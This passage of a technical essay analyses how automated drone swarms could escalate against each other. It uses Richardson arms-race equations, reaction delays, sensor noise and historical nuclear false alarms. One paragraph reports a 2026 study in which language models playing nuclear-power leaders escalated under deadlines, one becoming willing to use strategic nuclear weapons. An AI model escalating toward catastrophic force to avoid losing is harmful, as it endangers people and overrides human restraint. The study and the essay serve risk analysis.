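It is less clear whether the spiral then began again. On 23 April, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reported a price of $237.19, while The Daily Parker's *Amazon's $24m book* (2011) put bordeebook's copy at $977 and reported that profnath's could no longer be found. CNN reported that Eisen thought the price was escalating again. But from $134.97, the old multipliers would have taken bordeebook's price to $171, $217 and $275 on successive days, and neither reported price fits that sequence.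 At least one seller had probably changed its rule, and the loop could not run without a copy from profnath.

### Misjudging the other side's force

A side's response ratio can be higher than it intends if it misjudges how strong its own actions are compared with its opponent's. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) measured this effect in six pairs of people. A motor first pressed on one participant's left index finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram object. The two participants then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds at a time. Each was told to apply the same force they had just felt, and neither knew what the other had been told.

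The force rose by an average of 38% per turn. A full round is two turns, so the loop gain was about 1.9, compared with 1 if participants had matched the force accurately. After eight turns the force had risen by 3.2 newtons, to more than ten times its initial level. It rose significantly in all six pairs, so the result does not depend on one or two competitive participants.

To find the cause, Shergill and colleagues tested another twelve people individually. Each felt a force on one finger and then tried to reproduce it on the same finger. They used too much force when they pressed with the other hand, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled the motor. Shergill and colleagues propose that the brain predicts the result of its own movement and reduces the sensation accordingly, so a force that people produce themselves feels about half as strong as the same force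 from outside. Both participants in a pair could therefore honestly report that the other had pressed harder.

If the error is a fixed amount, it would add to the standing hostility and raise the resting level, while an error that is a multiple raises the response ratio and can make a stable pair unstable. The 2003 experiment found some of each. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (Valè, Tomić and colleagues, 2025) compared the two explanations on new and older data, including a group of 121 people, and found decisive evidence for a multiple.

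A drone has no such reflex, but its software can have an equivalent bias. For example, it might count every armed drone on the other side as a threat but disregard some of its own as defensive. In the case of the two swarms with ratios of 0.8, if each side's designers overestimated the other's posture by 38%, the effective ratios would be 1.10 and the loop gain would rise from 0.64 to 1.22. An overestimate of just over 25% on both sides would push the loop gain above 1.

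### Where the calculation goes wrong

The most common danger is probably relying on a response ratio measured in calm conditions. Software may respond to a 10% provocation with a 5% posture, then add three points for every further point of provocation. A test at 10% gives a ratio of 0.5, which looks safe. Above 10%, however, each side triples any further change from the other, so the loop gain between two such swarms is 9. Boyd shows that the local slope replaces the gain when the response is curved, so the analyst has to measure how much the response changes around each level that the forces might reach.

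The same provocation can produce different responses in different circumstances. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, since superseded, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but 75% of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended crises but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat. Win rates don't measure response ratios, and the crises differed in more than their deadlines. Still, measuring GPT-5.2's reactions only without time pressure would have led to badly underestimating its reactions under a deadline.

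When the ratios change during an encounter, a disturbance can grow even though the loop gain is below 1 at every moment. Suppose A has a reaction rate of 4 and B has 0.1, both have standing-down rates of 1, and they swap reaction rates many times a second. The loop gain is always 0.4, but the pair behaves almost as if both sides had the average reaction rate of 2.05, which gives a loop gain of 4.2. Martynyuk and colleagues prove that a pair with changing rates is stable if (k + l)² never exceeds ab, which for these swarms means that k and l must add up to no more than 1. This condition is stricter than necessary, since it rejects even the steady pair at 0.8, but it guarantees stability however the rates vary.

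The software may also respond to something other than the level of the opponent's posture. Richardson considered a version driven by rivalry, in which each side reacts to the gap between the other's arms and its own:

dx/dt = K(y − x) − ax + g

Here A's own posture appears twice with a minus sign, so its response ratio is K/(a + K), which is always below 1. With K = 1.5 and a = 1, the ratio is 0.6. An analyst who found the 1.5 in the code and divided it by a would wrongly predict a runaway. Richardson thought this version inadequate for nations because arms races do occur, but a designer might choose it because it prevents them. This version is safe only if the software aims to match the opponent's posture. If it aims for twice that posture, the ratio at the same settings is 1.2.

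A response to the rate of change produces the opposite error, making the system look safer than it is. Suppose each swarm settles at half of any steady posture it detects, but also raises its own posture by 1.2 points for every point by which the other's suddenly rises. In a test with a steady provocation, the response to sudden rises has no lasting effect, and the measured loop gain is 0.25. If a gust then makes one swarm's posture appear to jump by 10 points, the other jumps by 12, the first by 14.4, and so on until every drone is armed. For a disturbance to shrink, the product of the two swarms' responses to sudden rises, here 1.44, must also be below 1. To measure this product, engineers must make the simulated opponent change posture abruptly and record the swarm's first jump as well as the level at which it settles.

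## Reaction time: what delay changes and what it does not

Writers on flash wars usually treat short reaction times as the danger. Altmann and Sauer point out that software reacts within a split second, while a communication link can take a few seconds and a human decision a few minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania warns of chain reactions between systems that adjust their tactics in fractions of a second. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the possible risks.

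Armed forces want speed anyway. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026) reports that the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, praised Elon Musk's advice to "accelerate like hell". It also reports that both sides in Ukraine are deploying AI-powered interceptors, which are designed to react to the other side's machines.

In the delayed version of Richardson's equations, slow responses seem to be more dangerous than fast ones. Teresa Faria and Anatoliy Martynyuk conclude in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* that there is a reaction time beyond which "peace is impossible, even if both sides desire it".

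The two claims are compatible because they concern different delays. A delay in learning what the opponent is doing slows runaway escalation but neither causes nor prevents it. A delay in correcting one's own posture can destabilise a pair of forces that would otherwise be stable. Writers on flash wars worry mainly that software will escalate a conflict before a person can stop it, and slower escalation gives that person more time.

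### A delay in reacting to the opponent

Suppose each swarm knows its own posture at once but needs τ seconds to detect, identify and answer a change on the other side. For two identical swarms, leaving out standing hostility, the equations become:

dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax(t)

dy/dt = kx(t − τ) − ay(t)

Here y(t − τ) is B's posture τ seconds ago. As before, look for disturbances that change at a steady rate λ. With a delay, λ can be a complex number, whose real part is the rate of growth and whose imaginary part describes a swing. A disturbance that both sides share must satisfy the equation with the plus sign below, and one that raises one side while lowering the other must satisfy the equation with the minus sign:

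λ + a = ±ke^(−λτ)

The boundary between disturbances that die away and those that grow stays at k = a, whatever the delay. If a disturbance does not die away, the real part of λ is zero or more, so the left-hand side has a size of at least a and the right-hand side has a size of at most k. When k is smaller than a, the two sides cannot be equal, so every disturbance dies away. When k is larger than a, the equation with the plus sign has a solution at some positive λ, so the disturbance grows. This is because, as λ increases from zero, the left-hand side rises from a until it meets the right-hand side, which starts at k and never rises.

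What the delay does change is the speed. The table uses a standing-down rate of 1 per second.

| Delay in reacting | Stable pair (k = 0.8): disturbance halves every | Unstable pair (k = 1.5): disturbance doubles every | Unstable pair: 10% grows to 100% in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| 1 second | 6.4 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 34 seconds | 19 seconds | 62 seconds |

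When the delay is long, the growth is easy to estimate by hand. Each response is 1.5 times the provocation and takes the length of the delay plus about one second for the swarm to adjust. With a delay of 10 seconds, posture rises by half about every 11 seconds. The booksellers' programs on Amazon behaved in the same way. If they had repriced once an hour instead of once a day, the same multipliers would have raised the price from $100 to $1.7 million in less than two days instead of about six weeks.

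Delay makes the stable pair slower to recover from a false alarm. With a 10-second delay, the two swarms at k = 0.8 take more than half a minute to halve a disturbance that would halve in 3.5 seconds without the delay. Their resting levels stay the same, because an old reading of an opponent at rest matches a current one.

If the two sides have different delays, only the sum of the delays affects how fast they escalate. The delay factor in the equation for λ is then e^(−λ(τ₁ + τ₂)), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the delays of A and B, so a pair with delays of 0.2 and 1.8 seconds escalates exactly as fast as a pair with 1 second each. If A's software reacts in a tenth of a second and B's human operators take a minute, a disturbance at k = 1.5 still grows, but it takes about 53 seconds to double.

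These rates apply once a disturbance has settled into steady growth, and with a long delay the early stage can mislead an observer. If a gust briefly lifts A's posture to 10% in the unstable pair with a 10-second delay, A relaxes within a few seconds. B's response peaks at only 5.5%, about 11 seconds after the gust, because a brief provocation gives it little time to build up. A then peaks at 6.1% at 22 seconds, B at 7.6% at 33 seconds, and A at 9.9% at 44 seconds. Between the peaks both patrols are almost at rest. An officer who checked the screen after 15 or 20 seconds could reasonably think the incident was over, even though the loop gain is 2.25.

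### Why the result is general

The short proof covers two identical swarms with fixed delays, but the result holds much more widely. Mathematicians call a system *positive* if quantities that start at or above zero never fall below it. The two swarms form a positive system because a reading of the opponent can only raise posture, and the standing-down term stops lowering posture when it reaches zero.

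*Sub-homogeneous positive monotone systems are insensitive to heterogeneous time-varying delays* (Feyzmahdavian, Charalambous and Johansson, 2014) proves that a broad class of positive systems is stable with delays if and only if it is stable without them. The delays may differ between the sides and change over time, as long as they stay below some maximum, which need not be known. The theorem also covers software whose response levels off at high provocation, but not software whose response grows more than in proportion to provocation, like the earlier example that trebled its reaction above 10%.

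For the linear equations, the reason is fairly intuitive. Look for a level p for A and a level q for B at which both sides would be standing down faster than they react:

kq < ap and lp < bq

Such a pair of levels exists exactly when kl is smaller than ab, which means that the loop gain is below 1. Suppose that A has stayed below p and B below q for at least as long as the longest delay. A would have to be rising at p to exceed it, but at that level its standing-down, ap, is greater than kq, the strongest reaction that any past reading of B could cause. The same holds for B at q, so neither side can exceed its level, however old its readings are. The same argument applies to smaller and smaller levels, so the disturbance dies away.

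The argument also explains why changing delays are harmless when changing reaction rates are not. In the earlier example, two swarms kept swapping a strong and a weak reaction rate, and their postures grew even though the loop gain never exceeded 0.4. No single pair of levels p and q bounded both sides' postures, because the pair that worked before a swap failed after it. If only the delays change, the same pair works throughout.

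Control engineers can get the same result from gains. *Stability and performance analysis of linear positive systems with delays* (Briat, 2017) shows that a loop of two positive systems is stable if and only if the product of their steady-state gains is below 1. (For systems with several signals, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix replaces the product.) A positive stage amplifies a steady signal at least as much as any other, and a pure delay passes a steady signal on unchanged. An analyst can therefore add delays and averaging filters to the diagram of the border loop without recalculating its stability, as long as each one passes on a steady reading at its true value. *Asymptotic Stability and Decay Rates of Homogeneous Positive Systems* (2014) extends the result to some delays that grow without limit, and describes this insensitivity to delay as surprising because the stability of most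 systems depends on how long their delays are.

Averaging usually produces a spread-out delay. Radar software that smooths its track over several seconds responds partly to the present and partly to a fading record of the past. In *Effect of Grievance on the Dynamics of Arms Race*, Varma models this kind of memory in nations as a lasting grievance about a rival's past behaviour. Each nation reacts at one rate to the other's present arms and at a second rate to the fading memory of them. Two identical nations are stable if the sum of these two rates is less than the standing-down rate. How fast they forget does not affect this condition, provided that they do forget.

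Varma also reports undamped oscillations, but the formulas do not support this for identical nations. Every oscillating term dies away, and only a non-oscillating term can grow. In a worked example, the two reaction rates add up to exactly the standing-down rate, so the loop gain is 1. At that boundary the nations have no fixed resting point to return to, so both settle at about 97% of the first nation's initial arms from one starting point and at 78% from another.

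The theorems fail for software that, like the earlier example, responds to a sudden rise by jumping and then relaxing. A rise on the other side later lowers the software's posture, so the system is not positive. The theorems also fail if a swarm uses an old report of its own posture. The report may still show a high level when the swarm has already returned to rest, and the software will then keep recalling drones it should leave alone.

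### A delay in standing down

Suppose that a ground station on each side decides how many drones to arm or recall, and that its report on its own patrol is as old as its report on the other. The political scientist Walter Hill of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced equations of this type for nations. Hill (1978), in *A Time Lagged Arms Race Model*, put the same delay into both terms. Without the constants for hostility, the model is:

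dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax(t − τ)

dy/dt = lx(t − τ) − by(t − τ)

A lag between an order and its effect has the same result, unless the software tracks the orders already under way. Faria and Martynyuk describe their delay as the time for intelligence, parliamentary debates and factory construction, which combines two kinds of delay. Slow intelligence delays only a country's view of its rival, while slow debates and factory construction also delay the adjustment of its own arms.

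The trouble begins with a single quantity u that corrects itself on the basis of old information:

du/dt = −cu(t − τ)

If the product cτ is small, u returns smoothly to zero. According to *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020), when cτ rises above 1/e, about 0.37, u overshoots and swings, but the swings die away. Above π/2, about 1.57, they grow. At that upper boundary, one full swing lasts four times the delay (*Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations*, 2022), so the report is always a quarter of a swing old. When the patrol passes through its resting level, the report still shows the last peak, so the ground station is recalling drones at the maximum rate just when it should stop.

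Two identical swarms reduce to this single equation twice over. Let X and Y again be the distances of the two sides from their resting levels. Adding the equations gives one for the total, X + Y, with c = a − k. Subtracting them gives one for the difference, X − Y, with c = a + k. The difference has the larger c and reaches the limit at a shorter delay, so the pair is stable only if:

τ < π/(2(a + k))

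With a = 1 and k = 0.8, the limit on the delay is 0.87 seconds. The total would become unstable only at a delay of 7.9 seconds.

For unequal sides, Faria and Martynyuk prove that a pair with a loop gain below 1 is stable if and only if the delay is shorter than:

τ₋ = π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4D)]/(4D), where D = ab − kl

They also found that Hill's conditions amount to a limit three times as long, or 2.62 seconds for the two swarms. Faria and Martynyuk call this a minor mistake. The algebra may be minor, but an analyst who relied on Hill's limit would approve a pair with a delay of 1 second, in which the difference between the two sides swings once every 3.9 seconds and each swing is about 45% larger than the last. A difference of one percentage point would grow to ten in 24 seconds.

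Testing one swarm alone would miss this too. Under steady provocation, a single swarm with a standing-down rate of 1 per second and a delay of 1 second overshoots its target, then settles within two or three swings. The overshoot is still a useful clue, because in these models a swarm that measures its own posture without delay never overshoots under steady provocation.

Faria and Martynyuk leave open how the ratios k/a and l/b limit the permissible delay, and whether more aggressive countries have less right to "think slowly". For identical sides, the formula above answers both questions. Multiplying it by a gives:

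aτ < π/(2(1 + k/a))

In a pair with a loop gain below 1, k/a lies between 0 and 1, so the longest permissible delay lies between 0.79/a and 1.57/a. A stronger reaction, k, shortens this limit by at most half. The standing-down rate, a, matters more, and raising it also shortens the limit, contrary to the usual idea of restraint. If designers raise a from 1 to 3 per second and leave k at 0.8, the loop gain falls from 0.64 to 0.07, which makes the pair look much safer. But the permissible delay also falls, from 0.87 to 0.41 seconds, because a swarm that corrects itself faster makes larger errors when it acts on old information.

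### A seesaw or an arms race

Faria and Martynyuk interpret their delay threshold politically. They write that beyond it the system "breaks into an irreversible race", and they warn that slow decisions make an arms race worse. The mathematics supports part of this. They prove that increasing the delay further never restores stability, and in the model goodwill changes neither the threshold nor the loop gain.

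At the threshold, one side is above its resting level whenever the other is below, so the word "race" is misleading if it suggests that both sides arm together. The two sides move in opposite directions for any positive rates. In one of Faria and Martynyuk's examples, where A's rates are k = 3 and a = 2 and B's are l = 1/4 and b = 1, B falls by one unit for every six that A rises. For identical swarms the two movements are equal in size, so the swing does not change the total number of armed drones. With a delay of 1 second, the total returns to its resting level faster than it would without a delay, and its distance from that level halves every 2.7 seconds instead of every 3.5.

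In this pattern, one patrol arms more drones as the other arms fewer. The linear equations let these swings grow forever, but real patrols that normally keep 10% of their drones armed can swing down by only ten percentage points before one of them has no armed drones left and the equations stop applying. After that, whether the swings level off or become something worse depends on how the patrols' responses depart from a straight line at high and low levels.

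A balance of arms that swings back and forth can still be dangerous. In each cycle, each side in turn is much better armed than the other, so a commander who can see the pattern has a reason to strike when their side's lead is largest. This is a problem of crisis stability, and it calls for different remedies from a build-up on both sides.

Both sides can also swing together if the delays sit elsewhere. Suppose that each side sees its opponent at once but works from an old count of its own drones:

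dx/dt = ky(t) − ax(t − τ)

dy/dt = kx(t) − ay(t − τ)

With a = 1 and k = 0.8, the total now becomes unstable first, at a delay of 1.07 seconds, while the difference remains stable up to 4.2 seconds. Both patrols arm too many drones, notice late, recall too many, and start again, and each cycle takes about ten seconds. This is much closer to the alternating lulls and surges that Faria and Martynyuk describe, but it comes from different equations. Checking whether two oscillating forces rise together or in turn can help an analyst tell which delay is responsible.

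### The 1/e condition

The same article gives another number, 1/e, that could easily be mistaken for a safety limit. Faria and Martynyuk write that the system "risks getting out of control" if the product of response intensity and delay exceeds 1/e. For the identical swarms, the intensity is a + k, or 1.8 per second, so the condition requires a delay below 0.20 seconds. Their exact delay threshold for the same pair is more than four times as long.

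The condition belongs to a theorem about systems whose rates change over time. The proof replaces the delayed equations with ordinary ones, and for that it needs solutions that decay smoothly. In the single equation for u, a smooth decay at rate r has to satisfy:

re^(−rτ) = c

The left-hand side is largest at r = 1/τ, where it equals 1/(eτ). A suitable r therefore exists only if cτ is at most 1/e. Above that value, every disturbance overshoots and the method of proof no longer works, but the swings still die away as long as cτ is below π/2.

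Meeting the condition does not guarantee stability either. Two swarms with a = 1, k = 1.5 and a delay of a tenth of a second have a product of 0.25, which is below 0.37, but they still run away because their loop gain is 2.25. The theorem excludes this case because it also requires a related system without delay to be stable.

Faria and Martynyuk offer a stricter test that guarantees stability even when rates vary or delays differ. For identical swarms with constant rates, it requires τ(a + k) + k/a to be below 1. With the usual numbers, this limits the delay to 0.11 seconds.

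| Delay in both terms (a = 1, k = 0.8) | What changes there |
|---|---|
| 0.11 seconds | The guarantee that also covers varying delays ends |
| 0.20 seconds | Swings between the sides begin, but die away (the 1/e condition) |
| 0.87 seconds | Swings begin to grow (Faria and Martynyuk's exact threshold) |
| 2.62 seconds | Hill's limit, three times too long |

### When the human brake arrives

Suppose two swarms have the unstable setting, k = 1.5, and prompt knowledge of their own posture, and an officer can cut off the automated response 30 seconds after a false alarm. At the steady rates in the first table, posture grows about 590-fold in those 30 seconds if each side takes 1 second to react, and about threefold if each takes 10 seconds, although the loop gain is the same in both cases.

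If both sides are at 10% when the growth begins, the pair with a 1-second delay is fully armed after 11 seconds, and the officer arrives 19 seconds too late. If the delay is 10 seconds, the officer finds both patrols at about 30%. Writers on flash wars are therefore right that quick reactions can leave a person no time to rescue an unstable pair.

The same arithmetic gives the minimum delay needed for a human brake to act in time. Growth from 10% to 100% takes between five and six responses, each 1.5 times the one before, and each response lasts the delay plus about a second. If the brake acts after 30 seconds, the reaction delay must be at least 4.3 seconds on each side. If a person needs three minutes, in line with the few minutes Altmann and Sauer allow for deliberation, the delay must be about 31 seconds, which few commanders would accept from an automated defence.

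One side can also take this time away from the other. Suppose both start with a 10-second delay, and A's engineers then cut theirs to a tenth of a second. The time from 10% to fully armed drops from 62 to 34 seconds, so B's officers lose almost half of their margin although B has changed nothing. Altmann and Sauer quote a 2016 remark by Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, that shows how such a change might come about. Work said the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things "that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber operations, but conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force a rethink.

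An officer on one side can stop the exchange alone by cutting that side's response ratio far enough. With B's ratio still at 1.5, A's has to fall below 0.67 to bring the loop gain under 1, so halving it from 1.5 to 0.75 would not be enough. The reaction delay that gave the officer time to act also postpones the result. In the pair with a 10-second delay, B keeps reacting for another 10 seconds to what A was doing before the cut. B's posture climbs from 30% to about 44% before it starts to fall, and A's officer has to hold back during that rise or the exchange starts again.

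Officers may prefer to adjust the response gradually instead of cutting it. Suppose that officers on each side recall drones in proportion to the posture they saw when they began to deliberate, so that their correction is delayed by the time they take to decide. If the software adds no further delay, a shared disturbance at k = 1.5 grows at 0.5 per second, and the correction can stabilise it only if it arrives within 2 seconds, however forceful it is. A person who takes 30 seconds to decide can still switch the response off, but cannot keep the two forces steady by adjusting it.

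## Sensing noise and false alarms

Even without a delay, noise can make a side misread its opponent. Radar returns flicker, cameras mistake birds for drones, and gusts push drones around, so two patrols at rest still detect small false signals from each other. If the software responds in proportion to each reading, the side's posture swings with the noise. If it instead responds only when a reading crosses a threshold, noise occasionally triggers a response as strong as the one to a real attack.

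### Noise in a proportional response

Take the two identical swarms again, and let random gusts keep raising or lowering each side's posture. Let V be the variance of the shared level, which is the average of the two sides' postures. (Variance is the average squared distance from the resting level. Its square root, the standard deviation, is the size of a typical swing.) The gusts add to the variance at some constant rate N. The pair's own reactions reduce it at the rate 2(a − k)V, because a shared disturbance shrinks at the rate a − k and its square shrinks twice as fast. The two rates balance at:

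V = N/(2(a − k))

This variance is finite whenever k is smaller than a, so noise of this kind does not make a stable pair unstable, but it does widen the swings. With a = 1, raising k from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts a − k from 0.5 to 0.05 and multiplies the variance by ten. A typical swing of one percentage point would grow to 3.2 points.

Sensor errors are worse than gusts in this respect because the software multiplies them by the reaction rate, k, before they reach the drones. N then grows with k², and the same change in k multiplies the variance by 36 and the typical swing by six. Designers can reduce N by averaging several readings. Averaging delays the response, but a delay in reacting to the opponent does not move the stability boundary.

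The two patrols also move together. The difference between them shrinks at the faster rate a + k, so most of the remaining movement is shared, and the correlation between the two postures is k/a. At k = 0.95 the patrols rise and fall almost in step, even if the gusts on each side are unrelated. An officer who saw this might look for a common cause, such as a new order, when there is none.

### False triggers at a threshold

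If the software attacks when a reading exceeds four standard deviations of the noise, and the errors are normally distributed, about one reading in 31,600 will cause a false trigger. A system that takes ten independent readings a second will produce a false trigger about every 53 minutes, while one that takes a reading every minute will produce one about every 22 days. Adding drones has the same effect as taking readings faster, so a swarm of 100 that each take ten readings a second will produce a false trigger about every 32 seconds.

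Designers can raise the threshold or require several detections in a row. The table compares these rules for a real signal with an average strength of five standard deviations.

| Rule, at ten looks a second | Average time between false triggers | Average looks needed to detect the real signal |
|---|---|---|
| One look above 4 standard deviations | 53 minutes | 1.2 |
| One look above 5 standard deviations | 4 days | 2 |
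| Three looks in a row above 4 standard deviations | About 100,000 years | 4.3 |

Requiring three detections adds about 0.3 seconds on average, which seems a short delay, though at one look a minute it would add about three minutes. Designers could also lower the threshold, giving up the reduction in false triggers to detect weak signals sooner. Three looks in a row above 1.86 standard deviations produce about as many false triggers as one look above four, but they detect a weak signal of three standard deviations in about four looks instead of six.

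Satellite designers have made a similar trade-off. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, analyse the Soviet satellites that watched for American missile launches. They believe the infrared sensors used wavelengths at which the lower atmosphere absorbs reflected sunlight, which reduced false alarms. At these wavelengths the atmosphere also hides a missile until it has climbed at least ten kilometres, so the satellites lost roughly the first minute of warning.

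The figure of 100,000 years assumes that sensor errors follow a bell curve and are independent of each other. In real sensors, large errors are usually more common than the bell curve predicts, and successive errors are often related. A sun glint that lasts five seconds affects fifty looks in a row. If a strong glint occurs once a day, a rule that needs three detections will produce a false trigger once a day, just like a rule that needs one.

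### Errors that persist or spread

The best-known case of a persistent error is the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. According to Forden and colleagues' reconstruction, the sun, the satellite and high clouds above a missile field in Montana lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The system reported one launch, then others as more clouds caught the light, for a total of five. A rule that required three detections would have accepted them. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, rejected the alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. The Soviet Union then apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle, which, unlike repeated observations from the same angle, removes this kind of error.

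Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers the danger of that night somewhat exaggerated. The alarm apparently reached the General Staff automatically, but Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. At most, the leadership would have sent a preliminary command that made a launch order possible. Petrov also knew that the system was unreliable and new, having entered service only nine months earlier. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that false alarms are more common early in the life of a warning system. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that the alignment that caused the alarm may not have occurred before in those nine months. A drone patrol could also pass months of trials without meeting the one combination of light and weather that triggers a false alarm.

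A second kind of sensor offers much more protection than a second look, if the two sensors fail independently. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated the difference for the American system. Marsh used six serious false alarms in the late 1970s and 1980 to estimate a rate of about one a year. A system that requires both infrared satellites and radar is misled only if a second false alarm begins within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of this is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about one in 19,500, so Marsh put the expected wait at more than 19,000 years.

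Such a rule may have helped in January 1995, when Russian radars mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine missile. Forden and colleagues think that Russian satellites, which showed no launches from the American missile fields, reassured the leadership.

Other false alarms originated outside the sensors. In November 1979, someone loaded an American warning computer with a training tape that simulated a complete Soviet attack. Officers discovered the mistake by checking the raw satellite data. Marsh's figure of 19,500 does not apply to this kind of fault, because a single tape can simulate readings from every sensor at once.

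*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs a third case from declassified documents. At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the US Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later, 200. Within two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that received data from all the sensors, found no launches. Officers at the command posts became convinced that the data were wrong, but one still raised the alarm to a higher level, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alarm lasted 32 minutes. The cause was a 47-cent computer chip that put the digit 2 into messages at random. Three days later the same fault sent the crews to their aircraft again.

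The chip's error had produced real preparations, which Soviet intelligence could have detected. The reconstruction describes boarding the crews as arguably reversible and not escalatory in itself. Between two fast automated forces, whether that held would depend on how strongly the other side responded. Responding to an alarm can also make it harder to check. If a patrol arms while it checks a false alarm, the opponent may arm in reply, and the patrol's next look will then seem to confirm the alarm. A confirming look is therefore reliable only if it comes before the opponent can react.

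People sometimes stop an error because they do not all respond alike. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on alert. Staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order, whereas thirty copies of the same software would probably all have carried it out.

### Time to resolve and time to decide

A false alarm is also dangerous if the deadline for a decision arrives before anyone can show that it is false. According to figures Marsh obtained from NORAD, the number of conferences to evaluate a possible threat rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, and totalled 999 over the seven years. Only six alarms went on to the next level, a threat assessment conference. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and a change in the criteria for holding a conference.

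Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, compared the time needed to resolve an alarm with the time available for a decision. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they were prepared to launch on warning, before any missile had landed. If both superpowers adopted that policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

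Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built the same comparison into a larger model. They assume that the time to resolve an alarm varies exponentially around an average, y. If leaders have a time w to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is:

e^(−w/y)

Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* uses a central value of 3.5 minutes for the average time to resolve an alarm. Its central value for the time the United States would have to decide on an apparent attack by land-based missiles, under launch on warning, is about 20 minutes. Only 0.3% of alarms would take longer than that to resolve. For missiles from a nearby submarine, the decision time is 3.25 minutes, and 40% of alarms would take longer. At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would bring about 21 alarms. The chance that at least one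 would still be unresolved when the decision time ran out is 6% if all of them resemble land-based missiles and almost 100% if all of them resemble submarine missiles. The result is also very sensitive to the average resolution time. If it is six minutes instead of 3.5, the 6% becomes 51%.

An unresolved alarm does not necessarily lead to war. Marsh criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every evaluation conference as a false alarm and for assuming that retaliation would follow automatically at the deadline. Podvig's account of Soviet procedure also casts doubt on whether both sides would launch on warning. Barrett and colleagues instead gave leaders some probability of not launching. Their median estimate is a 0.9% chance of inadvertent nuclear war per year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The median estimate would fall to 0.3% if both countries kept their missile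 submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to decide.

Warning rules may also become less strict in a crisis. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, reported that NORAD gave intelligence about the political situation as much weight as a satellite or a radar, so during high tension one false sensor reading would have been enough for a high-confidence warning. NORAD also planned to treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

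Automatic retaliation at the deadline is a fair description of how two automated patrols are designed, so Marsh's objection is much weaker for them. Suppose the software receives 20 false contacts a day and takes half a second on average to resolve each one. If it must respond within two seconds, 1.8% of the contacts will outlast the deadline, or about one every three days. If a faster opponent cuts the deadline to half a second, 37% will, or about seven a day. Better sensors reduce this number by shortening the average resolution time, y, while a faster or closer opponent increases it by shortening the deadline, w.

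### A response that varies

Random error can also affect the strength of a response. The same approach may provoke a strong reaction in clear weather and a weak one in fog, or a learning system may change its behaviour between encounters. For example, each round of action and reaction might multiply the disturbance by either 0.5 or 1.6, with equal probability.

In a typical run, the two multipliers occur about equally often. Each pair multiplies the disturbance by 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, so after 20 rounds a false alarm of 10% has fallen to about 1%. But the average multiplier is 1.05, so if nothing limits the disturbance, its average over all possible runs grows by 5% per round and reaches 27% after 20 rounds. A minority of runs with many strong responses produces this growth. Between a sixth and a fifth of all runs reach full engagement at some point. A team that tried five runs would have nearly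 a 40% chance of seeing none reach full engagement.

Fradkov (2022), in *Dynamics and Stability under Iterated Sanctions and Counter-sanctions*, derives a condition for loops like this. In the model, each of two countries changes its sanctions in proportion to the other's latest change. If the two multipliers are constants, α and β, the changes die away when αβ is less than 1, as in the turn-by-turn version of the drone loop. Fradkov then adds independent random errors with variances σx² and σy² to the multipliers. The average square of the first multiplier is α² + σx², and that of the second is β² + σy². The average squared disturbance therefore shrinks if:

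(α² + σx²)(β² + σy²) < 1

For two swarms with average response ratios of 0.8, each ratio can vary with a standard deviation of up to 0.6. If the averages are 0.95, the limit is 0.31.

Fradkov also states that stability requires the two variances to add up to less than 1, but this does not follow from the formula, because a predictable, restrained side can compensate for an erratic one. If A's ratio averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2, and B's ratio is always 0.4, the variances add up to 4. The product is 4.25 × 0.16 = 0.68, so the pair is stable.

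Squaring gives large disturbances extra weight, so this test is stricter than a test of the average.

| Multiplier per round, with equal chance | Typical run | Average over all runs | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 1.2 | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| 0.3 or 1.5 | Shrinks | Shrinks | Grows |
| 0.5 or 1.6 | Shrinks | Grows | Grows |

For weapons, the stricter test is probably right, because rare, large disturbances cause the damage. That test still assumes the errors change from round to round. If the weather fixes the multiplier at 0.5 or 1.6 for a whole encounter, and the two values are equally likely, half of all encounters escalate without limit.

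### Misread moves and strict retaliation

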